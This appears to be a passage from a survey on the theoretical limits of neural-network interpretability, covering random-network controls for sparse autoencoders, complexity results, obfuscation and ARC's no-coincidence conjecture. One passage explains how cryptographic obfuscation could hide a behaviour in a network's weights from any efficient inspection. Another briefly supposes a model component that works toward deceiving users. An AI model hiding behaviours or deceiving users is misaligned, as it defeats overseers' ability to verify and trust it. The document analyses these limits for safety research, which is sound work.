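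### Networks that have learned nothing

Another check is to run a method on a network that can't contain what the method is supposed to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They randomly chose 100 entries from each SAE, and a language model described each entry based on text that activated it. The language model then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the entry.

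For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The SAE also often reconstructed the activations of trained and random versions similarly well. But the scores fell to near chance in another control, which replaced each token's list of numbers with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

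That last control suggests that the SAEs were picking up structure in the input. A random network still turns the same token into a consistent pattern, so an entry that responds to one word gets an accurate description and a high score. Random weights also preserve sparse structure already in the input. If the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most of the numbers in z are zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse z. Heap and colleagues found signs in toy networks that random layers may also make activations look sparser than their input, and left open which effect matters more in transformers.

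In the random models, a feature's activations tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, they spread over more tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The usual scores did not capture this difference because they measure how well a description predicts a feature's activations, and a description of a trivial feature can predict them very well.

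A high score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. SAEs may still find such things in trained networks, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim otherwise. Interventions provide separate evidence. For example, fixing Anthropic's Arabic entry at a high value made a trained model write Arabic, and a high score on a random network gives no reason to doubt that result.

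*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random-network check into a standard statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to B randomized copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

Twenty copies are enough to give a p of 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper tries this test on BERT, an early language model from Google, using probes that detect whether a film review is positive. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any of them from 100 random versions. In another experiment, probes read the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model. Much of that information was already in the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, before any block had run. The final layers of the trained model still did clearly better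 than random ones, so the blocks had added some information.

### Shorter descriptions and stricter rules

If many explanations pass, the shortest might be the best choice. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build on the minimum description length principle, which measures both parts of the bargain in bits:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behavior

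They set a limit on the corrections and look for the shortest explanation within it. Their worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its color. Each weight costs 8 bits, and each part or connection in the diagram costs 16:

| Way of dividing the classifier | Parts and connections | Weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table from all inputs to all outputs | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
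| Animal and color share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Animal and color are separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The shortest version is also the easiest to understand, because it separates two unrelated jobs. The criterion also offers an answer to the problem of unrestricted maps. Gauderis and colleagues count the length of the translation from the parts into human concepts, and a translation that needs an eight-layer neural network would be very long.

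Nobody knows how to measure that translation cost, which depends on the reader and isn't included in the table's figures. Gauderis and colleagues propose giving short codes to structures that people probably find readable, such as sparse ones. They prove that if the code ranks structures in the same order as human readability does, shortening the code improves the whole explanation. But much of the original question is whether a given code ranks structures that way.

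Description length also can't decide between equally long explanations, such as the algorithms (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), or the circuits A and B. And as Méloux and colleagues point out, one extra node seems a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Description length seems more useful for excluding contrived explanations than for choosing among reasonable ones.

Hu and colleagues instead propose rules of inference, drawing on neuroscience. Their rules separate claims that researchers often treat as the same, such as that a part affects a behavior and that it performs a particular operation. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but song recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its immediate effect exaggerates the region's own role in song. Researchers should therefore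 state which operation they think a part performs, and predict which other quantities will change when they disturb it and which will stay the same.

Another of their cases is a biological example of the A-and-B network. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a mouse's motor cortex, the activity that prepares a movement quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the delay ended. Either side could keep the activity going, which silencing only one side would not have revealed.

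Hu and colleagues also recommend repeating an analysis across random seeds, tasks and model sizes. If only a coarser unit of explanation stays consistent across these repeats, such as the region that unstable SAE entries share, they recommend using that unit instead. These rules would have prevented several of the overstatements described above. But they don't specify how much evidence is enough, and two explanations could satisfy all of them. In practice, prediction on new inputs is the hardest remedy to satisfy, because a map or label that merely fits its own examples will usually fail there.

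### One true explanation or a useful one

Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability could accept any explanation that lets people predict or control a network, even when rival explanations exist. Physicists have long accepted rival explanations in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

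*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes this view, with conditions. Researchers can choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Once they have chosen, the network determines which explanations do best. If several tie, researchers should, to be honest, list them all or describe what they have in common. Tests of usefulness also need controls, because a method can look useful on a benchmark and do no better than it would on a random network.

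Disagreement among the surviving explanations therefore matters only if it affects what someone needs to know. The three orders of addition give the same output for network R on every input, so anyone who only wants to predict its sums can use any of them. Someone who plans to remove a neuron, however, needs to know that R holds a, b and c separately. The 85 XOR circuits agree on the inputs 0 and 1, but the test does not guarantee that they agree on an input of 0.5.

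Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support this way. To conclude that no part of a model works toward deceiving its users, researchers would need every explanation that fits the evidence to rule out such a part, and for a large model they can't even list those explanations. Compact proofs avoid this problem, but so far they have given useful bounds on whole networks only when the networks are very small.

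## What cannot be done for an arbitrary network

To show that a network never does something, a researcher has to cover every input it could receive. Researchers have done this with compact proofs for some very small networks. An arbitrary network can have any architecture and any weights, including weights that training would never produce. For such networks, there are proofs that no method always works, and others that no method always works in a reasonable time. These results differ widely in what they assume and what they rule out.

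### Logic gates made of neurons

ReLU neurons can carry out any calculation that a digital circuit can. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then

NOT x = 1 − x
x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

For inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, a ReLU network can compute NOT x as 1 − x, x AND y as ReLU(x + y − 1), and x OR y as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). The AND formula gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the OR formula gives 0 only when both are 0. Every Boolean circuit can be built from these three gates, so anyone can copy a circuit into a network with roughly one neuron per gate.

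The copied circuit may contain a hard puzzle. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Each clause in parentheses becomes an OR gate with three inputs. A final neuron can then compute ReLU(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 2), where the c's are the outputs of the three gates, so that it fires only if all three clauses are true:

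| X₀, X₁, X₂, X₃ | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Final neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A logical formula with four true-or-false variables has only 16 possible inputs, but one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Deciding whether any input makes a formula true is called the satisfiability problem (SAT), and no known method avoids an enormous search in every case. A network can be built to compute any such formula, with one neuron that fires exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether a given neuron ever fires is therefore at least as hard as SAT.

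SAT is NP-complete, which means that its proposed solutions are quick to check and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for SAT exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

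Real networks also accept inputs between 0 and 1, which complicates the proof. Take the eight clauses that cover every combination of "X" and "not X" for three variables. No assignment makes all eight true. But if every input is ½, the three entries in each clause add up to 1.5, all eight OR gates output 1, and the final neuron fires anyway. Earlier proofs had gaps at this point, which Sälzer and Lange closed with an extra piece of network for each input:

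bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and negative in between. Adding it to the final neuron's input once for each variable keeps the neuron off in the example, because that input is now 8 − 7 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the inputs are between 0 and 1, the neuron can fire only if the formula has a solution.

Sälzer and Lange proved that questions of this kind stay NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, and for networks whose weights take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). The questions become easy if the number of ReLU neurons is capped. For each pattern of on and off neurons, the network is linear, and a standard method quickly finds a suitable input or shows that none exists. Twenty neurons have about a million patterns to check, and each additional neuron doubles that number.

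This worst-case limit rules out a method that is fast on every network, but not one that is fast on most of the networks people care about.

The two possible answers also differ in how easy they are to prove. A single input on which the neuron fires proves that it can fire. If the neuron never fires, no known type of proof is guaranteed to be short, and most researchers expect that no such type exists (the conjecture NP ≠ coNP). Safety claims are usually of this second kind, that something never happens.

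### The smallest circuit

Similar results apply to the search for circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that finding a small set of neurons that reproduces a network's output on a single input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it once, but there may be no fast way to find one.

If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the problem belongs to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder still. Even checking one proposed circuit is then difficult. The check feeds the same input to the circuit and the full network, adds a neuron that fires when their outputs differ, and determines whether any input makes that neuron fire. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

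Less ambitious searches are feasible. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network of six parts. Its inputs are x₁ and x₂, and ⊕ stands for XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂
output = v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄ ⊕ v₅ ⊕ v₆ = x₂

| Kind of circuit | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
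| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

In the locally minimal circuit, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as neurons C and D do in the four-neuron network. Removing only one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Of the last two circuits, one combines x₁ and x₂ and then removes x₁, while the other just copies x₂.

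A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find for a single input. Suppose a researcher deletes the parts of a network in some fixed order. The network works before any deletions and fails once everything is deleted, so at some step the circuit must stop working. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a step in about 10 tests for a network of 1,000 parts, but the resulting circuit may still be full of useless parts. The best procedure that Hadad and colleagues describe for locally minimal circuits may need on the order of a million tests for the same network.

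Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits for several standard vision models, despite the worst-case hardness. Their method joins each circuit to the full network and uses network-verification software to prove that the two outputs stay close throughout a region around chosen inputs. The certificates cover only those regions, so they avoid the hard question about all inputs. Circuits chosen by testing sample inputs, by contrast, failed under extremely small changes.

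All of this assumes P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved or disproved by December 2026. If P = NP, both hardness results for circuits would fail, since the harder class would collapse too. Even then, the problems might remain impractical to solve. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as fast in theory, but it would need 10³⁰⁰ steps for n = 1,000. Similarly, Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the consequences of P = NP for cryptography would depend on how efficient the new methods were.

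### Most networks have no short description

Another limit needs no unproved assumption at all. Suppose a network's file is n bits long, so that an architecture has 2ⁿ possible files. A description is also a string of bits, which some fixed program turns back into the file. The number of descriptions more than k bits shorter than the file is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1

Each description produces at most one file, so fewer than one file in 2ᵏ can have such a description. For k = 20 bits, which is less than three letters of ordinary text, that is less than one file in a million. A cleverer description language doesn't help, because the count is the same for every language.

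One MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has about 20.5 million weights, which take 328 million bits to store at 16 bits per weight. Fewer than one in 2^3,000,000 of the possible settings of those weights can be described with even 1% fewer bits.

The argument is about exact copies of the weights, but an explanation doesn't need to reproduce them exactly. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer changes the file but not the function it computes. Ignoring the order of 6,400 neurons, however, saves only about 72,000 bits, or 0.02% of the layer. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 saves much more, leaving 82 million bits, but the same counting argument applies to the rounded files, and almost none of those can be shortened either.

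A better objection is that a short description can leave out most of the bits and still contain everything of interest. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string has nearly the highest possible complexity, yet "it's random" covers everything important about it. This point comes from *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical ways to explain networks. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the part of the description that captures structure. A typical network with random weights is simple by that measure.

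Most arbitrary networks have no short description from which someone could reconstruct their behavior on each input, but many may have a short description of their average behavior. We can't infer from this whether a particular trained network has either kind of description, because training doesn't draw weights at random.

The argument also gives no way to identify the networks that lack a short description. Computing a string's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description, is an undecidable problem, meaning that no program can do it for every string, however long it runs.

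### Rice's theorem and unlimited memory

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that nearly every general question about program behavior is undecidable. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program does with its inputs, not on how its code is written.

Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever prints "yes". For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P finishes, so the checker could decide whether P finishes, for every P. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible, so no such checker exists.

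Gurushankar and Grover's *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) applies the theorem to one definition of understanding a network. The definition starts from neuroscience and the idea that people who understand a system should be able to fix it. The investigator receives the system's complete wiring and the function that each node computes, and must produce a program of limited length. Given a desired behavior, this program must return the smallest set of changes that would produce it, where one change alters what one node computes at one moment. If too many changes would be necessary, the program must report that.

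No program can play the role of investigator for every system, even with no limit on the length of the program it produces. The smallest set of changes that gives a system the desired behavior is empty exactly when the system already has that behavior. A universal investigator could therefore decide whether any system has a given behavior, which contradicts Rice's theorem.

Some systems do satisfy the definition. In one example, a message travels along the diagonal of an N-by-N grid of nodes. Redirecting it to the node in row i and column j takes |i − j| changes, and a very short program can compute which ones.

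The impossibility proof requires nodes that can hold infinitely many values, such as all fractions. A number with unlimited digits can store unlimited information, and Siegelmann and Sontag had already shown that networks of such nodes can run any computer program. The networks must also be able to run for as long as the program requires.

A real network meets neither condition. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, and a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always finishes. Gurushankar and Grover prove that when each node can take only finitely many values, their systems are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states. A program can answer any question about the outputs of such a network by trying all the inputs.

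Problems that are undecidable in general become decidable for a fixed finite network, but solving them by brute force would take far too much computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Whether a method better than brute force always exists again involves the P versus NP problem.

The theorem would apply again to an idealized system in which a network could write to unlimited storage and run forever, but only to open-ended questions, such as whether the system will ever take a certain action. Whether it will do so in its first million steps on a given input is decidable, because someone can run it for that many steps and check.

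Undecidability also doesn't prevent proofs about individual programs. For example, the proof for MIPS's addition program covers binary numbers of any length. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that succeeds for every program, but it would be strange to require that of a method for explaining networks.

### Programs that hide how they work

Cryptography poses a more direct problem, because it concerns finite networks whose behavior may be simple. Obfuscation means rewriting a program to hide its workings without changing what it does. Ideally, nobody could learn anything from the rewritten program that they couldn't learn by running it. *A basis for all cryptography* (2015) explains that theorists proved this impossible for some programs.

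They then turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. For example, a × (b + c) and (a × b) + (a × c) always give the same result by different steps. After obfuscation, someone may be able to tell that the program computes one of the two, but not which. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) gives the formal condition for two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size that compute the same function:

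|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here iO is the obfuscator, and D is any efficient test for telling the two results apart. As the security setting λ increases, the obfuscation becomes more secure and the right-hand side shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ.

The gate construction turns an obfuscated circuit into a neural network. For numbers stored as bits, |x| can be computed as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) or as x + 2·ReLU(−x). Someone could pad the shorter circuit to the same size as the other, obfuscate both and convert them into networks. Both networks would compute |x| correctly, and every weight would be open to inspection. But no efficient method could recover the original algorithm from the weights, because it would then tell the two networks apart, which the definition of obfuscation rules out.

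Obfuscation doesn't hide a fact that can be read from every program of a given size for the same task. It also doesn't hide what the program does on any input that someone tries. But in principle, whoever builds a network could hide a behavior in it that no efficient inspection of the weights would find.

Whether such obfuscation exists depends on unproved assumptions. Researchers proposed candidates from 2013 onward and others broke many of them. In August 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built the first version that relied only on widely studied assumptions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography* (2020). It was far from practical use. The title of their follow-up paper, cited in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026), names the three assumptions behind the later version:

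| Assumption | What has to be hard |
|---|---|
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) over F_p | Solving linear equations, in arithmetic modulo a prime, when chance has corrupted some of the answers |
| Decision linear (DLIN) | Recognizing a certain hidden relation between elements of a group, in practice points on special elliptic curves |
| Pseudorandom generators in NC⁰ | Distinguishing true randomness from the output of a generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits |

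On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published the year's best-known cryptographic result, a quantum algorithm for problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An unreleased Claude model found the algorithm. The result does not affect these three assumptions, because none of them concerns lattices. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that an attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

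The original 2020 construction used an assumption about unstructured lattices. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption That Protects The Internet* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The results are more worrying for some obfuscation schemes meant to resist quantum computers. One recent candidate relies on NTRU, a problem about structured lattices, and on a new assumption that researchers have had little time to attack.

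DLIN is more at risk. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that AI labs have privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. When asked what was affected, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the security company Cloudflare, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was. Nobody has published the details. If there is an efficient attack on elliptic curves in general, DLIN would be false for those curves, and the security proof for the three-assumption version would fail. That would rule out this way of achieving obfuscation, but other ways might still work.

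The evidence that LPN is hard improved slightly in 2026. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) showed that random instances of a closely related problem are hard, even with little noise, if certain questions about error-correcting codes are hard in the worst case. One unconfirmed threat to the obfuscation result appeared that year, but nobody published a break of its assumptions.

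### A reason that only a computer could check

The limits so far do not rule out a weaker hope, that every striking property of a network has an explanation a computer could check quickly, even if no person could read it.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has an explanation. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. In February 2025 Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, turned Gowers's proposal into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

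Take a Boolean circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, built from reversible gates so that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that kind, and if the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is about

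(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, about a million inputs should produce about a thousand hits, and the chance of no hits is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have no hits for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

Neyman conjectures that there is a fast program V that takes a circuit and a short string of advice and outputs yes or no. For every circuit with the property, some advice would make V output yes, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would. The advice serves as an explanation, which V checks.

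The conjecture is much weaker than a demand for proofs because V doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Whether an input gives a hit then depends only on its last 2n bits. The final n of those are zeros, which leaves 2ⁿ cases instead of 2²ⁿ. Each case has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving a hit, so there is about a 37% chance that none does and the circuit has the property. V may accept all such circuits when given advice identifying the unchanged bits, although most of them lack the property. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

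Obfuscation doesn't refute the conjecture, either. The advice for an obfuscated circuit could contain the original circuit, the reason it has the property, and the random numbers the obfuscator used. V could repeat the obfuscation and check that it gets the same circuit. So a short explanation exists, but someone who has only the finished circuit may have no feasible way to find it. This is why ARC hopes to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms, instead of analyzing only the final weights.

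An explanation of this kind might be useless to a human reader. Neyman says ARC wants explanations that other programs can use, for example to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic that never shows up in tests. It isn't looking for explanations people can understand, because it thinks it would be risky to assume that the structures relevant to safety will be understandable.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. In a comment, Neyman reports that small circuits with the property had structure obvious at a glance, but small circuits have little room for less obvious structure. In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, awestover predicts that the principle holds for many compressible systems but not in general. ARC's Jacob Hilton has also narrowed what counts as a coincidence. If 10 bits can specify any of about 1,000 possibilities, each with a 1% chance of occurring, Hilton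 would expect about ten to occur and wouldn't look for a reason behind each one.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a version closer to neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They worked out when a wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, so that a pattern in the outputs would be surprising. This happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU averages about 0.4 and meets them only if that average is subtracted.

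The conjecture remained open in 2026. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Researchers could still find a particular V that seems to work. He says ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction if the conjecture is false for a deep reason rather than because of a flaw in its wording.

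ARC has put more of its effort into a goal that it calls more concrete in *Competing with sampling*. It wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights alone, at least as accurately as sampling (running the network on random inputs) does with the same amount of computation. It has an algorithm that does better than sampling for plain multilayer networks with random weights.

Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure, and the algorithm would need advice describing that structure. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of how such advice would work. The author would see it as a serious warning sign if ARC kept failing to find one.

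## Why only networks that perform well need to be explained

A method that has to work on every possible network runs into hard limits, but nobody needs to explain every possible network. That observation is the basis of an argument for optimism about decomposition:

1. The impossibility and hardness proofs apply to methods that must handle every network, including ones that hide puzzles or have random weights.
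2. People use only networks that perform well, and those come from a few architectures that happen to train well.
3. Gradient descent finds their weights, using text, images and other data full of regularities.
4. A method of explanation therefore needs to succeed only on networks of that kind.

The history of training offers a precedent for this reasoning. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts a theorem that Blum and Rivest published in 1992 about networks with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each either on or off. Given a list of examples with the right answers, deciding whether any weights make such a network classify every example correctly is NP-complete. Engineers nevertheless routinely train networks with billions of weights. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they need only a good fit to the data they have, rather than a perfect fit to every conceivable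 list of examples.

However, a problem can be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) shows that when weights are chosen at random in any of several natural ways, most networks are hard to learn to predict from examples of their inputs and outputs. This result assumes that it is hard to show that random logical formulas have no solution. Interpretability researchers start with an advantage because they can see the weights. But a typical network with random weights can still be as difficult as a specially designed one, so the argument depends on what real data and gradient descent do to the weights.

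### Versions of the argument

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, come close to this argument without stating it outright. They want people to use neural networks to discover algorithms but not to run them. Another AI would extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. MIPS did something similar for very small networks.

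They write that "the remarkable power of neural networks comes from their differentiability, not from their inscrutability". Because a network is differentiable, a gradient shows how to improve every weight at each step, whereas someone searching through Python programs has no such guide. They argue that once training has found a good algorithm, the network has no further advantage, and code that does the same thing should perform just as well.

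This is a good reason to think that unreadability isn't what makes networks perform well, but it doesn't establish that every good network has a readable equivalent. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves describe the inner workings of language models as far too messy to verify easily.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk, Tegmark conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write code, people can put a modest part of what they know into Python, and more capable AI systems might be able to put in much more. Tegmark reports that AI systems given a human specification produced verified programs 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. But nobody has such a specification for a language model, so these results don't show whether knowledge can be extracted from a network.

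Some skeptics predict the opposite, that as systems grow more complex, explanations of them will become too complex to be useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. But people designed only the architecture and the training procedure, and training produced the weights, which hold most of what needs explaining.

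Ayonrinde and Jaburi state most explicitly what has to be true. They accept that no general algorithm could find the best explanation for every model, dataset and purpose, and hope instead that the Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds. In its strong version, people can understand everything important to the behavior of certain intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak version, they can understand most of it.

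Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not specify which intelligences they mean by "certain intelligences". They refer to an "explanatory complexity class" but leave others to define it. They hope that understanding is universal in a way similar to computation, where Turing showed that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. They give no arguments that either version is true, and ask complexity theorists and philosophers to prove or refute them. Even if true, the weak version would offer little reassurance to anyone looking for rare, dangerous behavior, which could fall outside the "most" that people understand.

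### What good performance doesn't guarantee

Having to explain only networks that perform well removes an obstacle, but it doesn't provide a method that works. To conclude that decomposition will succeed, we also need the premise that these networks have a readable structure.

Taken literally, the premise that a network that performs well must have an explainable structure is false. Performance depends only on a network's outputs, and very different calculations can produce the same outputs. Obfuscating an excellent network, or adding neurons that cancel each other out, would leave its performance unchanged. The premise therefore has to be limited to networks that training finds, and nobody has proved such a claim for realistic ones.

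This problem arises in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a paper on feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a neuron to show what the neuron detects. The paper disproves general claims about the method by constructing counterexamples, then discusses how often ordinary training would produce such networks. The counterexamples are simple functions, so training could plausibly learn them. Determining how likely this is would require a detailed account of which networks training produces from realistic data, and such an account would also settle some of the largest open problems in learning theory.

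A network's ability to generalize tells us something about it. Suppose an input consists of four bits, so there are 16 possible inputs and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign each a yes or no. A learner sees the right answers for 12 inputs. Sixteen of the assignments fit those answers, one for each possible combination of answers to the other four inputs. If all 16 are equally likely, any strategy gets half of the remaining answers right on average. This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem.

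*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) concludes that networks can succeed only by relying on regularities that real datasets share. For example, word frequencies follow a similar curve in many languages, and images and sounds both have structure at several scales. A network that predicts new text well must have learned some of these regularities.

A good network is a kind of summary of its training data, but an interpretability researcher needs a summary of the network itself. A model with 10 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, has only one weight for every thousand tokens. Even so, there may be no shorter version of the model that a person could read.

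### Simple for a network, simple for a person

The best theoretical support for the premise is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions among the many that fit the data. Simon and colleagues describe it as part of the modern statistical explanation of why such large networks generalize, but add that researchers still need to work out how training produces it.

Part of the bias may be a matter of counting. Take a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. Let each w be −1, 0 or 1, and let b be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. That makes 36 settings:

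| What the neuron computes | Number of settings |
|---|---|
| Never fires | 12 |
| Always fires | 12 |
| Each of 12 other functions, such as AND, OR or "x₁ is 1" | 1 |
| XOR or its opposite | 0 |

Picking settings at random would give "never fires" 12 times as often as AND, and would never give XOR. If something similar holds in large networks, most of the settings that fit the training data compute something fairly simple, and training is likely to end up at one of them.

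But "simple" here means easy to build from a network's operations. To add 3 and 6 modulo 7, a person adds them and subtracts 7. The network trained on modular addition used trigonometry instead. If people had not known trigonometry, the network would have been just as simple in this sense but much harder for them to read.

A selection effect also works against the premise, because people usually don't train a network for a task if they can write a short program for it. Simon and colleagues invite readers to write a function that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, and point out that people invented deep learning because such tasks are difficult. The networks in use are therefore mostly used for problems for which nobody had a readable solution. These networks may still be understandable, since people often understand solutions they couldn't have found themselves, but the selection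 effect is a reason not to infer much from the tidy examples.

### Similar features in different networks

If a network packed concepts together by accident, another network with different starting weights should pack them differently. But Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different starting weights, sizes and architectures often arrive at similar representations. In one case, image generators with quite different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In another, the representations of language models became more like those of vision models as the language models improved.

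The argument from performance depends on this trend. The trend suggests that good networks reflect something in the data that people can also study, and that a description of one network might help in describing another.

The convergence may be weaker than it looks. According to Simon and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that it depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. Many measures compare which inputs two networks treat as alike. Rotating all of a network's activations changes every neuron but preserves the distances between inputs, so two networks can score as very similar on such a measure without sharing any parts. Some studies have found matching individual neurons, which is better evidence for shared parts. But the small networks that learned to combine group elements learned different representations from the same mathematically defined set.

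Even if all good networks converged on the same solution, people might not be able to understand it. But convergence would make the work of understanding it worthwhile, since researchers would have to do that work only once.

### InceptionV1, retrained

The most direct evidence for the premise comes from InceptionV1, the image network with the cat-and-car neuron. When researchers first studied it, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has retrained it with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, and the rest of the network is broadly readable too.

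Better tools alone can't explain this, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. He also trained the improved version across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, we would instead expect those networks to pack unrelated things together for lack of room.

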